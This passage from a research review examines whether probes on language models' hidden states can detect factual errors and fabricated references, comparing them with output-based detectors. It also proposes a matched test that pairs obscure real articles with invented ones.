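The detectors worked well when the model answered without using much information about the subject. When the model used such information and still answered incorrectly, the best detector was only moderately better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

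Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined unassociated errors as those that depend little on the name, so a detector that uses attention to the name should find them easily. But the contrast also appears with the hidden state at the last token, the answer's probability and the subject's popularity, none of which they used for sorting.

An overall score can hide the problem. Associated errors made up 16 percent of Llama's errors. If a single detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be the weighted average, 0.89. That looks reliable even though about one error in six would be hard to detect. Associated errors also made up a larger share of errors for famous subjects, about 29 percent for the most popular compared with about 1 percent for the least popular.

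Training a model to decline had similar limits. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of Llama to decline questions that led to unassociated errors and another to decline questions that led to associated errors. They also trained both to keep answering questions the original model got right. The first version declined 82 percent of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but also 29.5 percent of questions the original model got right. The second declined only 33 percent of new questions that led to associated errors.

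The experiment used short factual completions, and none of the work discussed here applied the blocking test to references. Still, some fabricated references look like associated errors. When GPT-4 attributed an invented book to Hillier and Lieberman, it drew on their real connection to operations research. The invented *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* article, which lists three real authors who work on its topic, may have a similar origin. Such references are also the most likely to convince a specialist, so the most plausible fabrications could be the hardest to detect from the model's internal signals.

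### Correct answers that the model doesn't write

A model can also contain some trace of the right answer while it writes a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. They looked at failures, meaning cases where the first token of the correct answer didn't have the highest score. They measured each failure by the margin

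M = z(correct token) − z(strongest alternative)

where z is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. A negative margin means that the model begins with something else.

They then checked whether the correct token was already detectable in the middle layers. A failure counted as "readable" if the correct token scored higher than all of the alternatives, which were up to eight answers to other questions of the same type, such as other birthplaces. With the logit lens, 23 to 42 percent of failures were readable, and with a trained probe, 27 to 31 percent were. A control probe with randomly chosen "correct" answers flagged 10 to 15 percent as readable, about the rate expected from picking among nine candidates at random. So the middle layers do contain a trace of the correct answer in some failures, but the methods often disagreed about which ones.

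Next they raised the final hidden state's support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. The correct token then ranked first in 83 to 92 percent of all failures, compared with at most 0.6 percent after a random change of the same size. But only 31 to 38 percent of the full answers were right, because the model often got the rest of the answer wrong. Readable failures were no easier to repair than the others. These numbers come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects an error that distorted several results in the first version.

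The phrasing of a question also affects whether the model outputs a fact it has stored. For some facts, the model answered correctly with one prompt format but not with another. Copying a late hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one recovered the correct first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with at most 12 percent when the state came from a different question.

These results partly support the idea that a model's hidden states can contain correct information that is missing from its output. But the results don't provide a way to detect fabrications, because both the reading test and the repair require the correct answer in advance. They would also be of little help with a wholly invented reference, which may have no correct version for the hidden states to contain.

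### Do hidden states add anything to the output?

A detector inside the model is worth the trouble only if it does better than one that uses the text and its probabilities. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a large advantage for hidden states. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, had the model read each one with every possible answer, and computed a direction:

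d = average of [h(correct answer) − average h(wrong answers)]

To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state pointed furthest along d. On science questions, this was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model, than choosing the option the model gave the highest probability. For judging single answers from one model, the method had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for probability.

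The comparison favored the hidden states, because the direction was learned from 50 labeled questions, while the probability score used none. Their lead also disappeared on text the model wrote itself. When the researchers used the direction to choose among five of a model's own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3 percent. Taking the model's most likely answer gave 36.0 percent, and a perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7 percent. The researchers attribute the failure to a difference in format, since the model's own answers were longer and more varied than the multiple-choice options.

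The gap is even wider in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 and output-based methods reached only 0.44 to 0.64. A score of 0.44 is worse than guessing, and other output measures do much better. Next-token entropy, for example, reached 0.94 in one of the trivia tests by Obeso and colleagues. A study that compares its probe with a weak output measure will tend to find that the model's internal signals carry more information than its output.

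Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a stronger comparison, and one of their tasks involves invented identifiers. They gave two models descriptions of computer attack techniques and software weaknesses, and asked for the matching code from two standard catalogs. An answer was an error if it contained a code that doesn't exist. They trained a classifier on everything available outside the model's hidden states, including the code itself, the rest of the text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the hidden states and measured

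gain = AUROC(output and hidden states) − AUROC(output alone)

The hidden states did well on their own, but they added only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the code already had an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room to improve. That score is probably too optimistic for codes the classifier hasn't seen, because the same code could appear in both the training and the test data. The gains were larger, at 0.03 and 0.06, on multiple-choice questions, where the answer's text is a weaker clue to whether it is right.

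How much internal signals help also depends on the kind of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded each question and checked whether any version produced the right answer. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. Internal signals were more informative than output signals for these errors. However, the detection methods they tested flagged confident mistakes less readily than answers in which the model expressed uncertainty. A benchmark that counts both as hallucinations may therefore make a detector look better at catching confident inventions than it is.

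### Truth, familiarity and likelihood

Familiarity may explain several of these results. A model is more often right about familiar subjects, so a probe that measures only familiarity will predict errors without detecting whether a particular answer is true.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions about famous people and gets 45 right, then answers 50 about obscure people and gets 5 right. A probe that scores every answer about an obscure person high and every answer about a famous person low has an AUROC of 0.90, which matches the LoRA probe's score for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers. But within each group the probe gives every answer the same score, so it can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones, and its AUROC is 0.5.

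A probe might also separate invented details from recalled ones by their probability, because a model tends to give invented details a low probability. The last hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, so a probe near the end of the model can pick up much of the same information. The probe might also use surface form, since fabricated references may have more generic names or more recent years.

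The timing of some probes supports the first explanation. Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on hidden states after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything. These probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, on trivia and other knowledge tests, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Because there is no written answer to judge at that point, the probe must be using something about the question, the subject or the answer the model is about to give.

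Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured how much of a probe's ability to predict correct answers from a model's internal signals can be explained by the question's text. Kazei compared the probe with simple classifiers given only the question's words, length, subject area and intended difficulty. The test used 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that probably appeared in the training data. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. On the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate.

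The result was very different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe beat the text classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. When Kazei tested the probe on a different set, it kept most of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. Kazei notes that Llama 3's later training taught it to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal.

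Llama's advantage could still come entirely from familiarity with the people in the questions. A classifier that counts words can't estimate a person's fame from a name that appears only once in the data, but Llama often can.

Researchers can separate truth from likelihood by including false answers to which the model assigns high probability. The associated errors in the experiment by Cheang and colleagues come close to this, because neither the answer's probability nor the subject's popularity distinguished them from correct answers. The hidden state at the last token still did, with an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. These are probably the best estimates from these experiments of how much hidden states reveal beyond familiarity and likelihood. They may still be too high if the model makes more mistakes on some types of question than on others, since a probe could then learn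 the question type. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same type of question would show whether they are.

### A matched test for references

None of these experiments compares obscure real references with invented ones that look equally obscure. The Bielik tests did this for names, but spelling may have helped the probes. A sound test for references could start with several hundred real articles that have few citations and appeared well before the model's training data ended. It would pair each article with an invented one that has the same format, topic, journal, year, number of authors and title length in tokens. The words and names in each pair should also be about equally rare in ordinary text.

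The tested model's own probabilities should be one of the competing detectors, not a criterion for matching the pairs. A model that remembers an article tends to give its details a higher probability, so matching on probability would discard many of the articles it remembers.

The researchers would also need to find out which real articles the model can recall, for instance by giving it each title in several separate sessions and asking for the authors. This divides the records into three groups:

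| Record | What a probe for recall should do | What a probe for familiar-looking text might do |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and the model recalls it | Score it as recalled | Score it as recalled only if the names are well known |
| Real, but the model can't recall it | Score it much like an invention | Same as above |
| Invented | Score it as invented | Score it as recalled if the names are well known |

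Even a probe that detects recall perfectly will flag many real articles as invented, because no signal in the model can confirm that an article exists if the model has learned nothing about it.

A fourth group, real articles published after the training data ended, would show whether the matching succeeded. The model can't recall these articles, so a probe that separates them from their invented partners must be using some difference in wording or format that the researchers missed. If the matching succeeded, the probe's AUROC on this group should be close to 0.5.

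People wrote the real titles and a model would probably write the invented ones, so their styles are likely to differ. A second set of records could avoid this by swapping the author lists of two obscure articles on the same topic. Each title and each author list would then appear once in a true record and once in a false one. A detector that uses the title or the authors separately can do no better than chance, so it needs information about which authors wrote which article. This test covers only altered records, because all the titles are real, but it directly measures whether a model can recognize that a title and an author list don't belong together.

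Researchers should keep the same authors and identifiers from appearing in both the training and test data, and should choose the layer on a separate set of records. They should report how much the hidden states add to a classifier that already uses the text, the probabilities and the model's repeated answers, as Li and colleagues did. They could also count how often the probe gives the invented member of a pair the higher score for invention. With 400 pairs, a probe that performs at chance will usually be right 45 to 55 percent of the time, so 58 percent would be hard to attribute to luck.

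Testing a probe on prepared records is only a first step, because a model may not process text it reads in the same way as text it writes. A probe that passes should next score references the model generates on request, while people look up each reference without seeing its score.
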